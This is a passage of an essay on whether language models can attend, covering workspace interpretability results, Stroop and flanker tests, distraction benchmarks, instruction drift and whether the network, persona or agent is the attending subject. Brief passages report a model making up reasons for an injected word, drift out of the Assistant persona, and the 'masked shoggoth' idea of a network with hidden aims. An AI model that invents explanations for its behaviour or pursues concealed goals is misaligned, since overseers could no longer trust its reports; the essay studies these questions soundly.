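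The same information enters the J-space under one question but not under another, so something must be selecting it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the selection mechanism. This is a serious gap for a theory of attention, because that mechanism is the part that would do the attending.

### The invited commentaries

Anthropic asked outside researchers to respond to the work and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop *global neuronal workspace* theory, on which the comparison is based. According to this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters the brain's workspace, which makes it available to many specialised circuits at once.

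Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, and they were most struck that nobody had designed the J-space. At first they had doubts about *ignition*. In the brain, a faint stimulus either dies away or suddenly takes hold across a wide network, and they asked for evidence of the same all-or-nothing entry in Claude. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two words, such as two countries' names. In the early layers, the network's state tracked the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, and near the tipping point the choice varied between sentences. Dehaene and Naccache had predicted this pattern, but it is less clear that contents compete for entry as sharply as they do in the brain.

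They had also objected that 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. The experiments with lists partly answered this objection. They accept that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas, but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble ours.

Dehaene and Naccache's remaining objection concerns recurrence. In the brain, signals loop back through the same circuits and can keep a thought going for as long as it is needed. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token. They think two things may make up for this. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as when they compute 3² − 2 by squaring 3 and then subtracting 2, and the text a model writes feeds back into it. But without input or a task, nothing in Claude keeps running. This matters less for attention than for consciousness. A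 system that only responds could still select what to respond to, but it couldn't let its mind wander or call it back, which according to James is most of what voluntary attention involves.

The second commentary comes from Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems. They separate three claims that the word "workspace" combines. The weakest is that some representations are available for report, reasoning and control. They think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream with limited capacity, shared means of entry and shared effects. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace in the full traditional sense, connecting separate modules.

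They are not yet convinced that there is a single stream. Perhaps some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, and the two kinds hardly affect each other. The lens would find both, since it picks out anything that tends to influence later words. The J-space's unusual influence may then reflect how the researchers looked for it.

This distinction matters for Watzl's theory in particular, because it holds that a subject's mental states form a single net of priorities. A stream whose contents compete for limited room would be a good candidate for such a net, but a loose collection of accessible representations would not. The list experiments, in which a new category drives out the old one, are evidence for a stream, and so is a finding about attention heads. About 1% of the heads in the workspace layers are especially good at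 copying J-space contents from one position to another. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its J-space fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but want to see heads that carry the whole J-space faithfully, not just fragments of it.

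J-space directions line up strongly with the weight matrices that determine what attention heads carry, but less strongly with the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend. So the workspace looks more like content that the heads carry than a mechanism that directs them. This is only modest support for the idea that a model steers its own attention from a central place.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. According to Anthropic, he independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights anyone can download. Those findings are therefore less likely to be a quirk of Claude or of Anthropic's tools. Anthropic has also released its code and a demonstration on open models, so others can check the rest.

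### Attention schema theory

A person who can direct their attention usually has some idea of where it is. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory*, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it models the body's position. On this theory, people who say they are conscious of something are reporting what is in the model. The model leaves out how neurons compete with one another and depicts attention as a kind of inner experience.

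Attention schema theory is one of several theories from which Butlin, Long and others (2023) derived a list of indicators of consciousness to look for in AI systems. It bears on control because it implies that a system with an attention schema represents its own attention as well as what it attends to. The cooperating agents that Normandale and colleagues describe are some evidence that such a schema is useful.

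Gurnee and colleagues think several of their results fit the theory. When Claude held citrus fruits in mind, the lens showed "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". The first two tended to appear in earlier layers, as if the model represented the act of thinking before what it was thinking about. When Claude described its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the places they checked.

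But "thinking" might be there for the same reason as "orange". The prompts told the model to concentrate or to imagine, and mentioning a concept is enough to prime it. A model with no schema could represent "focused" because the instruction was about focusing. To show that such words describe the model's attention, we would want them to track it, for example by fading when the model's attention to the citrus fruits lapses. We would also want the model's control to get worse when researchers remove these words from its representations.

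Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. It usually failed, and the bridge appeared in the lens. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither ever appeared when Claude was told to think about the bridge, and both were much rarer in the same model before the later stage of training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers have not shown that the failure causes these words, so they don't conclude that Claude noticed its own lapse. Being told not to think of something might itself bring up the idea of failing, whether or not the model then fails.

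Lindsey's earlier work gives better evidence that models can monitor their internal states, though unreliably. He added a concept vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, often before they had written anything that could have revealed it. Anthropic's publicly released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but false alarms were common in some versions trained to avoid refusals and in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In another experiment, he inserted an odd word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it was more likely to say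 it had meant the word and to make up a reason. The model was evidently using a record of what it had been about to say, but because it invented the reason, its explanations can't be taken at face value.

### Control or getting ready to speak

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that they have little to do with attention. Training rewards a model for writing about whatever the prompt asks for, so a request to think about aquariums activates the mechanisms for writing about aquariums, while the instruction to copy a sentence keeps the model from writing about them. Lindsey thinks the effect he found probably relies on these mechanisms. The same objection applies to the Jacobian lens, which is designed to find what a model is disposed to say.

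This doesn't obviously count against the models, because people also direct their attention in roundabout ways. Helmholtz could keep a pattern of lines in view only by setting himself to count them, which is a way of preparing to answer a question. On Wu's theory, attention is selecting something in order to guide a response, so the test is whether the selected thing guides any response, and speaking is a response.

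By that standard, the experiments that ask about line length and the language of a passage are stronger evidence than the most famous ones, which use "aquariums" and "orange." In the stronger experiments, the task determines which fact enters the workspace, and changing that fact changes the answer. An experimenter who got this result from a person would say that the question had directed their attention. In the famous experiments, the model copies the same sentence whether or not it represents "aquariums" or "orange," so the representation guides nothing. This is closer to imagining something on request than to attending to it.

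The best evidence against the sceptic comes from an experiment in which the model had to avoid a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave it sentences that hinted at an answer, such as one about tourists who ate croissants, saw the Louvre and went up a well-known iron tower. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 items on which it could reliably do both. Then they removed the J-space direction for the implied answer ("France" in this example) at different depths.

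Removing the representation of France from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name France or avoid it, as we would expect if the representation there only prepares the model to say the word. When the representation was removed from the earlier layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but when told to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Suppressing the word therefore seems to have depended on the early representation, since removing a mere preparation to say the word should have made the word less likely. Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested a test of this kind, compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex when people and other primates suppress a habitual response.

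Nobody had told the model to think about France, and the prompt didn't name it. The model introduced the concept because the task required it, and used it to counter its initial tendency. This is a modest form of the ability Jennings illustrates with the child who looks away from the marshmallow. But the child has their own reason to resist, while the model was following an instruction for one question. An experimenter can direct a person's attention in the same way, but only because the person was already directing it at other things before the experiment began.

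## What models treat as salient and what distracts them

Bees can't tell researchers what they are attending to, so researchers infer it from how the bees behave. One thing guides a bee's response while others don't, and the bee can sometimes keep pursuing its goal when something more striking appears. Researchers can test language models the same way, even when only the developer can see a model's internal activity.

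A model may fail such a test because it can't use the relevant information, for example if it can't make out the colours in an image, or because it can use the information but gives priority to something else. The failure is evidence about attention only if we can rule out the first explanation, so a good experiment includes trials in which nothing competes with the relevant information.

### What models keep when they shorten a text

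Someone who had to sum up the woman's inbox in ten words would probably mention the stroke and drop the newsletters. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to measure learned salience. Thirteen models from 2023 and 2024, up to GPT-4o, summarised clinical trial abstracts, meeting transcripts and sections of research papers in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers compiled questions that such summaries tend to answer, such as what condition a trial treated. They split the full text's answer to each question into separate claims and scored each summary by

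salience of a question = claims the summary supports / claims in the full answer

If an abstract makes four claims about side effects and the 50-word summary supports one of them, side effects score 0.25 at that length. The most salient questions are those that even a very short summary answers.

The models had a clear order of priority. Even ten-word summaries of trials usually gave the focus of the study and the condition it treated, but most summaries under 100 words left out the study design and the statistical significance. The order didn't simply follow how often a topic came up. Only 26% of the abstracts reported side effects, but summaries of those abstracts included them consistently.

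The researchers then asked the models and 18 experts to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The correlation between a model's ratings and the importance implied by its own summaries averaged only 0.33, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. It was 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between the summaries and the experts' ratings was 0.24. For instance, physicians rated statistical results 5 and the models rated them 4.0, but the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

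Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences matched the experts' ratings at 0.22, almost as well as the models' summaries did. The comparison used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so even a random selection kept most of the content. The models' rankings were nearly identical from one run to the next (0.98), but this isn't very informative for the same reason, since the random summaries reached 0.92. A stricter measure of whether repeated summaries contained the same individual claims gave about 0.75 to 0.80, which is better evidence that the models had stable priorities. The experts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with one another at 0.60 about meetings but only 0.16 about astrophysics. They also rated questions without writing any summaries, and their own summaries might not have matched their ratings either.

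On Wu's theory, the gap between what models say is important and what they keep doesn't matter much. The side effects guided the summary even if the model didn't call them important, and people can't always report what guides them either. A deflationist would say that the scores measure only influence. The gap matters most to those who think attention expresses a subject's own priorities. The person in Archer's example can come to see that rudeness to a waiter matters and notice it next time. If a model's stated view of what matters has little to do with what it selects, changing that view may not change what it selects. What models said was important matched what they kept more closely in stronger models, but all of these models are now old.

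### Following a rule against a habit

In the *Stroop task*, which dates from 1935, people see colour words printed in a different colour, such as RED in blue ink, and have to name the ink's colour. Reading is such a strong habit that they slow down and make more mistakes, though they mostly succeed.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a plain-text version of the Stroop task, with a written colour label in place of the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and the label matched to 55.5% when they clashed. In earlier data from people doing the original task, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. When the word and label clashed, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, which accounts for more than four-fifths of their errors. People made this mistake 4.2% of the time.

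Model size made a big difference. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, a clash lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than it did in people, and that difference could be due to chance. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the comparison left out the strongest systems. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) found a related problem in very small models, those with one or two billion parameters. When a prompt gave familiar words new meanings, the old meanings still interfered in most cases.

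In the *flanker task*, people respond to the middle item in a row and ignore its neighbours. If they must press one key for C and another for B, the neighbours in BBCBB correspond to the wrong key. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave this task to six open models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. The models did almost perfectly when the neighbours agreed with the middle letter. When the neighbours conflicted with it, the models were 40–60% accurate, compared with 93–96% for people. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did far better.

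| Model | Neighbours agree | Neighbours conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| A version of it trained to reason | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

Reasoning may have helped the models find the middle letter rather than ignore its neighbours, so it may not have given them control over their attention. There were only two keys, which makes a score near 50% hard to interpret. If the neighbours had always determined the answer, accuracy would have been close to zero. An earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), suggested that the models might have trouble with the idea of the centre. One model's reasoning supports this suggestion, since it raised the possibility that "middle letter" meant the third in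 the sequence.

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested models on images of coloured words in lists of different lengths. *AI fails classic attention test*, PNAS Nexus' summary of the 2026 version, reports that GPT-4o named the ink correctly 91% of the time with five clashing words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held steady up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives lower figures for forty words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so the problem lasted at least into the models of 2025.

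Here we can largely rule out an inability to use the information, because the models' accuracy was nearly perfect when the items were strings of X's in coloured ink. They could evidently see the colours and list them in order, and failed only when there was a meaningful word to read instead. Their success when the words and ink matched is weaker evidence, since they could have managed that just by reading.

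Patel and colleagues blame the transformer architecture, which they think lacks a top-down mechanism for setting priorities according to a goal. The results don't establish this, since the same architecture succeeds on five-word lists. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude avoided saying "France", also suggests that models can learn to suppress a habitual answer. Patel told Dolan that he doesn't claim language models can't do the task, and that more training would probably let them handle longer lists. He thinks this would be a skill at one task rather than general control. To test that, researchers could train a model on long Stroop lists and see whether it improved at a different task in which a rule conflicts with a habit.

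The wording of a rule can also make it less effective. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao et al., 2026) tested older and smaller image models on images of single colour words. When the word and ink clashed, CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to captions, picked the right word for 97.8% of images but the right ink colour for only about 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters, about 78% of its answers matched the ink, so here too the word had been interfering. Qwen2-VL, a model that can answer in sentences, named the ink colour correctly 60.0% of the time when asked a short question, but 31.1% of the time when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word. Mentioning the word may have primed the model, much as telling Claude not to think of something brought that thing to mind. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged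 from 24% to 97%, so a single prompt is a poor measure of how well a model can follow a rule.

### Irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported a famous result about distraction in language models that is now out of date. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they added a plausible but irrelevant statement to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

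A repeat of the experiment in March 2026, with newly written statements, at first produced a similar drop. But many of the statements were not clearly irrelevant. For example, if a problem gives both this month's price and last month's, a careful reader may wonder why last month's is there. When only the 117 of 945 statements judged clearly irrelevant were kept, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about 2 percentage points. GPT-4o was also in the original experiment, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drop. Another language model chose which statements to keep, and it may have discarded the ones that mislead language models. But when a second model made the selection, it kept about three times as many statements, and there was still no clear drop.

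Giving priority to a fact because someone mentioned it reflects a reasonable guess about what the speaker wants, so it would be odd to count it as a lapse of attention, whether in a model or in a pupil taking an exam.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), all six models tested did worse on maths problems as the number of irrelevant facts rose from one to fifteen. On problems of one fixed depth, the accuracy of Grok-3-Beta's reasoning steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant fact to 19% with fifteen. The decline was steeper when a problem needed more steps. But Grok-3-Beta got fewer than half the steps right even with one irrelevant fact, so some of the decline may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than distraction.

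*DAGGER* (2026) describes a similar test in Bengali. The most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question, as when a problem about one child's apples also mentions her brother's. One small model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning seems to reduce distraction but not remove it. Models trained to reason still lost 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text as standard models.

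*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it solves simple sums with irrelevant statistics added. The model's attention heads put much more weight on the irrelevant tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The extra weight could have caused the errors, or it could have resulted from them, because a model that is already using the irrelevant numbers will also attend to them. To find out which, researchers would have to reduce the weights and see whether the answers improved.

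### Instructions that fade

In a long conversation, a model's attention is divided between its instructions and everything written since. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that attention to the instructions decays as the text grows.

The softmax shows how this could happen. Suppose a head gives the instruction a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so among 100 other tokens the instruction gets 148/248 of the weight, or 60%. Among 10,000 it gets 148/10,148, or about 1.5%. To keep its 60%, its score would have to rise by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Fading can therefore be avoided, but only if something in the network raises the score as the number of other tokens grows. Patel and colleagues identify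 a failure of this kind as the underlying problem, according to their paper's abstract as given in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. The arithmetic can't confirm that diagnosis, because attention weights are a poor guide to a token's influence.

*DIAL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to work a given concept into its replies to ten requests in one conversation. When only the first turn specified the concept, two methods scored 0.14 and 0.20 by the tenth turn, about the same as the 0.16 scored by a model that had never received it. But a sensible reader might also have dropped the concept, unless the first message made clear that it applied to all ten requests.

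The same doubt applies to *Drift No More?* (2025), which set a word limit and other constraints, then followed them with requests that made them harder to keep. In a four-turn example, GPT-4.1 kept to the constraints throughout, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the limit in the second and third turns and came back within it after a reminder in the fourth. The small model could write short replies, and the limit was in its input the whole time, so either it prioritized the newer requests or it failed to retrieve the limit without help. Asking it to state the limit just before replying would help to distinguish these explanations. If it gave the right number and then exceeded it, a failure to retrieve the limit could not explain the long reply.

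Other designs try to separate them over longer conversations. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the model has to remember 12 key facts over up to 200 chaotic turns. The whole conversation fits into the model's input, so the text is still available when the model loses a fact. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has models track a changing situation for 100 turns, with either the full history or a checked record of the current state. If a model does better with the record, it can do the updating, but the full history interferes. The model's own earlier replies may be part of the problem, since the paper cites evidence that models carry their past mistakes forward.

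### Agents drawn off task

Agents that use computers face distractions closer to those of daily life. An agent booking a flight may encounter a pop-up, a recommended hotel or an unrelated chat message, none of which need be an attack. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues put agents in such situations. Both general models and models specialised for operating computers got distracted. Better perception alone did not reliably help, which points to a problem with what the agents prioritise. But agents seem to be more robust when they receive a structured list of what is on the screen as well as a screenshot. This suggests that some of them had trouble identifying what they were looking at.

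Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of disturbance. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents on common interface problems across several platforms. *OmniGUI* (2026) has 709 tasks and gives phone agents sound and video as well as images. Irrelevant sound and video interfered with the agents, which did much worse when two audio streams played at once. This resembles dichotic listening, but people can pick out a voice by its location or pitch, whereas an agent that receives a mixed recording may not be able to separate the voices. Running the same task with one stream at a time would show whether the agent can follow each voice alone, but not whether it can separate them in a mixed recording.

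### Whether distraction counts against attention

People get distracted too, and nobody concludes that they can't attend. Distraction seems to require attention, because there has to be attention to draw away. When a kernel smoother estimates a farm's rainfall poorly because one station's reading is wrong, we don't say that the reading distracted it.

On Stroop lists, language models name the colours of X's correctly but fail when the items are words, and a word that distracts them under one instruction is the right answer under another. This pattern tells us more than a deflationist's description of a wrong answer as just the output of a function that gives words too much influence. It is what we would expect from the biased-competition model of vision, in which a goal influences the competition without deciding it. The deflationist can accept that there is a competition and still ask why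 we should call it attention.

On Wu's theory, a model that says "red" when it sees RED in blue ink has selected the word to guide its response. If the model can attend at all, it attended to the word but lacked control over its attention. People who misread a Stroop item briefly lack the same control. The Stroop results therefore count against top-down attention in long lists, but not against attention in general.

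For those who think attention requires a subject with its own priorities, it matters more whether a model can return to its goal after being distracted. Watzl's swimmer is still swimming when the current carries them back a little, and for James concentration consists of bringing the topic back. When a user has to remind a model of its word limit, the user is bringing the goal back, whereas a reasoning model that restates the rule before each answer does at least part of this itself. Patel regards reasoning and running code as ways of avoiding the Stroop task, like a person blurring their vision so as not to read. That seems right about code that reads the colours directly, because the word no longer interferes, but too harsh on a model that repeats the rule to itself, because the word can still interfere.

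Some evidence suggests that extra computation helps models handle conflict more generally. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that control improves with the computing resources available. People also handle a conflict better just after dealing with another one, which is a subtler sign of control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for this effect in models, but warns that an earlier conflict might just make the task clearer to them.

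Reasoning helps less when a model has to infer that its priorities should change. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, learn only whether each choice was right, and have to notice when the rule changes without warning. In de Langis and colleagues' experiments, healthy adults were right about 77% of the time, while the best reasoning model was right 53% of the time, even with advice on strategy. The models tested were small, with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts tests designed for rodents, no open model solved more than 10% of trials in a maze that requires keeping track of changing conditions, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial. On another CheeseBench test, most of the leading models scored between 10% and 40%, while an open model reached 95%.

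## Which part of an AI system could be the one attending

When a user reminds a model of a word limit and the model then keeps to it, something has returned to a goal. It could be a component of the network, the whole network, the character the network plays, the agent built around it, or just the user. Wu's condition requires a subject that selects, and his critics want that subject to have priorities, so we can't apply either theory until we know which of these is the candidate subject.

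For each candidate, we can ask whether it selects some information over the rest, whether what it selects guides what happens next in the service of a goal, and whether it keeps that goal when circumstances change. The third question comes from Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, which counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state despite disturbances. Ascribing the goal must help us predict or understand the system, but no deeper mental state is required. By this standard, a bacterium has goals, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking anything.

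### Heads and forward passes

An attention head selects in a thin sense, and what it selects can change the output, as the "Aunt Sally" experiment showed. But it does not maintain a goal. If researchers stop one head from attending to "Sally", that head does not compensate, though a later one may. The network still tends to get the name right, so if there is a goal here, it belongs to the network.

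A forward pass uses the whole network, but it produces scores for only one token and is too short to keep a goal through any change. So it matters whether successive passes form something that lasts. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that they don't, because only the text so far and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next. He concludes that users are under an illusion when they think they are talking to something that persists.

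Beckmann and Butlin reply that later passes also draw on stored keys and values that the network computed at earlier tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links at token 101 (8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 positions). This count is weak evidence on its own, since many links may carry nothing useful. They have better evidence from a rhyme that Claude wrote. Asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The concept of a rabbit was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Attention heads carried it forward to shape the words that led up to the rhyme, so a selection in one pass guided several later passes towards a goal.

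Birch could answer that the system can rebuild the stored keys and values from the text, and operators routinely do this when they move a conversation to another server. But only the same model will reliably rebuild the same plan. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit", because the plan to write "rabbit" was never in the text. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, over the model in general or any particular machine. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which can survive a change of model. The virtual instance is the better candidate for a plan that exists only in the network's activity, but the thread seems just as good for a written goal such as booking a trip, because the new model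 would read the same instruction and carry on.

### The Assistant character

A language model can write a story in which David gives Linda a lukewarm job reference because he wants the job himself. We explain the reference by David's ambition, not the network's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the chatbot people talk to is also a character. In this account, a network first becomes a *base model* by learning to predict text, and so learns to simulate many characters. Post-training, the stage that turns the base model into a product, then selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant.

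A detective in a novel attends to footprints only within the story, and the author does the actual selecting. The Assistant's choices have real effects, such as a ticket to Lisbon, but something real still has to make those choices. If the Assistant is just a set of traits, it can't select anything. One of Beckmann and Butlin's proposals, the *model-persona view*, avoids this problem by identifying the mind with the machinery in the network that contributes to behaviour when the model is in a particular character. The Assistant would then be part of the network, or a way the network operates, and could do the selecting.

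There is evidence that a model's priorities depend on the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. When the model played the Assistant, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it played an evil character, activity was strong for phishing. We may therefore have to mention the character as well as the network to explain what a model treats as worth doing.

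The character doesn't always last. In a conversation from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant as a simulated user in emotional distress kept talking. Beckmann and Butlin studied what keeps a model in character, using a conversation in which another model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to talk as though it were conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored keys and values at the model's own earlier tokens by about 15% along the direction associated with the Assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model called itself a "language model" every time with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it. Evidently, a model can stay in character by attending to its own past activity. The experiment is preliminary, and it doesn't show how much models normally rely on this.

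### How post-training changes the workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space of a post-trained model with that of its base model. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. Before the user had asked anything, the Jacobian lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one in the post-trained model. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, although the two models later gave similar answers.

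The same thing happened with nine prompts in which the user mentioned a death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words of sympathy ranked high in both models during the reply, but while the models were still processing the prompt, these words tended to rank higher in the post-trained model than in the other model. Gurnee and colleagues say that post-training gives the workspace the Assistant's "point of view".

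They also found signs that the post-trained model monitors what the Assistant does. When the model played one of 40 other characters, from a demon to a parent, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. These words also appeared in conversations where the Assistant had drifted out of character, but not when the model was playing Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model. The "damn" that followed an instruction not to think about something appeared in 30% of trials with the base model, less than half as often as with the post-trained model.

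In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, far more than in the base model or after a forced factual error. Yet Claude went on to argue for the option it had rejected in 88% of cases. When the researchers forced a factual error or an absurd preference on behalf of someone else, it argued for the forced answer only 3% of the time. The network apparently registered a conflict with the Assistant's preferences, but this rarely guided what it wrote, so the "BUT" is weak evidence of attention on Wu's theory.

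These results favour the trained network or the character over any single head. No single head combines the number, the name of the drug and the medical knowledge needed to judge the dose. The concern for the user's safety also appears in conversations about quite different hazards. But we can't tell from these results whether the network or the character attends. The base model already has a workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that it favours anyone's point of view. If selecting what enters the workspace is attention, a network can attend before it has a settled character, and post-training changes what it attends to. Someone who thinks attention needs a subject with priorities could say that there was no attention until post-training produced the Assistant.

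There is also a simpler explanation for the "point of view". A post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can prepare its reply while it reads the message. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this themselves, and preparing early doesn't obviously require a subject. Researchers could remove "dangerous" from the workspace while the model reads the message and see whether it then misses the overdose. If it did, the early reaction would at least be guiding the response.

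A result from Beckmann and Butlin seems to conflict with the idea that the Assistant is always present. They forced Qwen to stay close to the Assistant on the Assistant axis while it wrote, but didn't intervene while it read. Its position on the axis during the user's messages was almost the same as without the forcing, so they think the model uses the axis there to represent the user. Both findings could be right, since a network can represent the user's character while preparing the Assistant's reply. But in that case it is misleading to picture the Assistant reading the message.

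Researchers also disagree about how special the Assistant is. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short news summaries as 22 characters, and then asked it, in each character, whether it had written them. For the characters least like the Assistant, such as a pirate, the best predictor of a "yes" was

advantage = H(text, read as the Assistant) − H(text, read as the character)

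where H is the model's average uncertainty about each next token. If the uncertainty is 3 for the Assistant and 2 for the pirate, the advantage is 1, and the pirate is more likely to claim the text. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was still among the three best points of comparison. This suggests that the model judges other characters against the Assistant, though the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. On the other hand, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on stories about human characters passes their traits to the Assistant, even though the stories aren't about it. In one case the trait was talking about crows. The Assistant may be the standard for other characters and still be made of the same material.

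Marks and colleagues describe two pictures of what lies behind the Assistant. On the "masked shoggoth" picture, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the "operating system" picture, the network only runs a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. In a shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is unsure whether post-training creates goals and agency beyond those of the characters. One way to find out would be to look for a goal that stays the same whether the model is playing the Assistant, a pirate or a villain. Such a goal would probably be the network's. The preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured changed with the character, which is evidence against the masked shoggoth picture, at least for those preferences.

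### The agent with its tools and memory

An agent that books travel has a network, tools, and perhaps a file of notes that it reads at the start of each session. Dung thinks agency varies along five dimensions, so one system can have more of it than another in some respects and less in others. The table applies his dimensions to two systems given the woman's request, a chatbot that can only write to her and an agent with tools and notes.

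| Dimension | What it involves | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing a state despite disturbances | Returns to the trip after she changes the subject | Finds another flight when the first is full |
| Autonomy | Starting to act, and learning, without intervention | Waits for her message | Checks the inbox every hour once someone has set it up |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Advises her | Buys the ticket |
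| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Writes an itinerary | Holds the booking until she replies |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons it can reflect on and revise | Disputed | Disputed |

Chai and Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent if it learns the layout of a room, as long as we remember how limited it is.

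A person has these capacities in one body, but in an AI system they may be spread over several parts. Suppose the agent discovers that an airline's website rejects the woman's card, writes this down, and uses a different card next month. The network's weights haven't changed, so only the system that includes the notes has learned anything. The notes can also bring back a goal after an interruption, as they do for the hero of *Memento*, but they don't attend to anything. The whole agent is the best candidate for what keeps a goal over weeks, while the network does most of the selecting.

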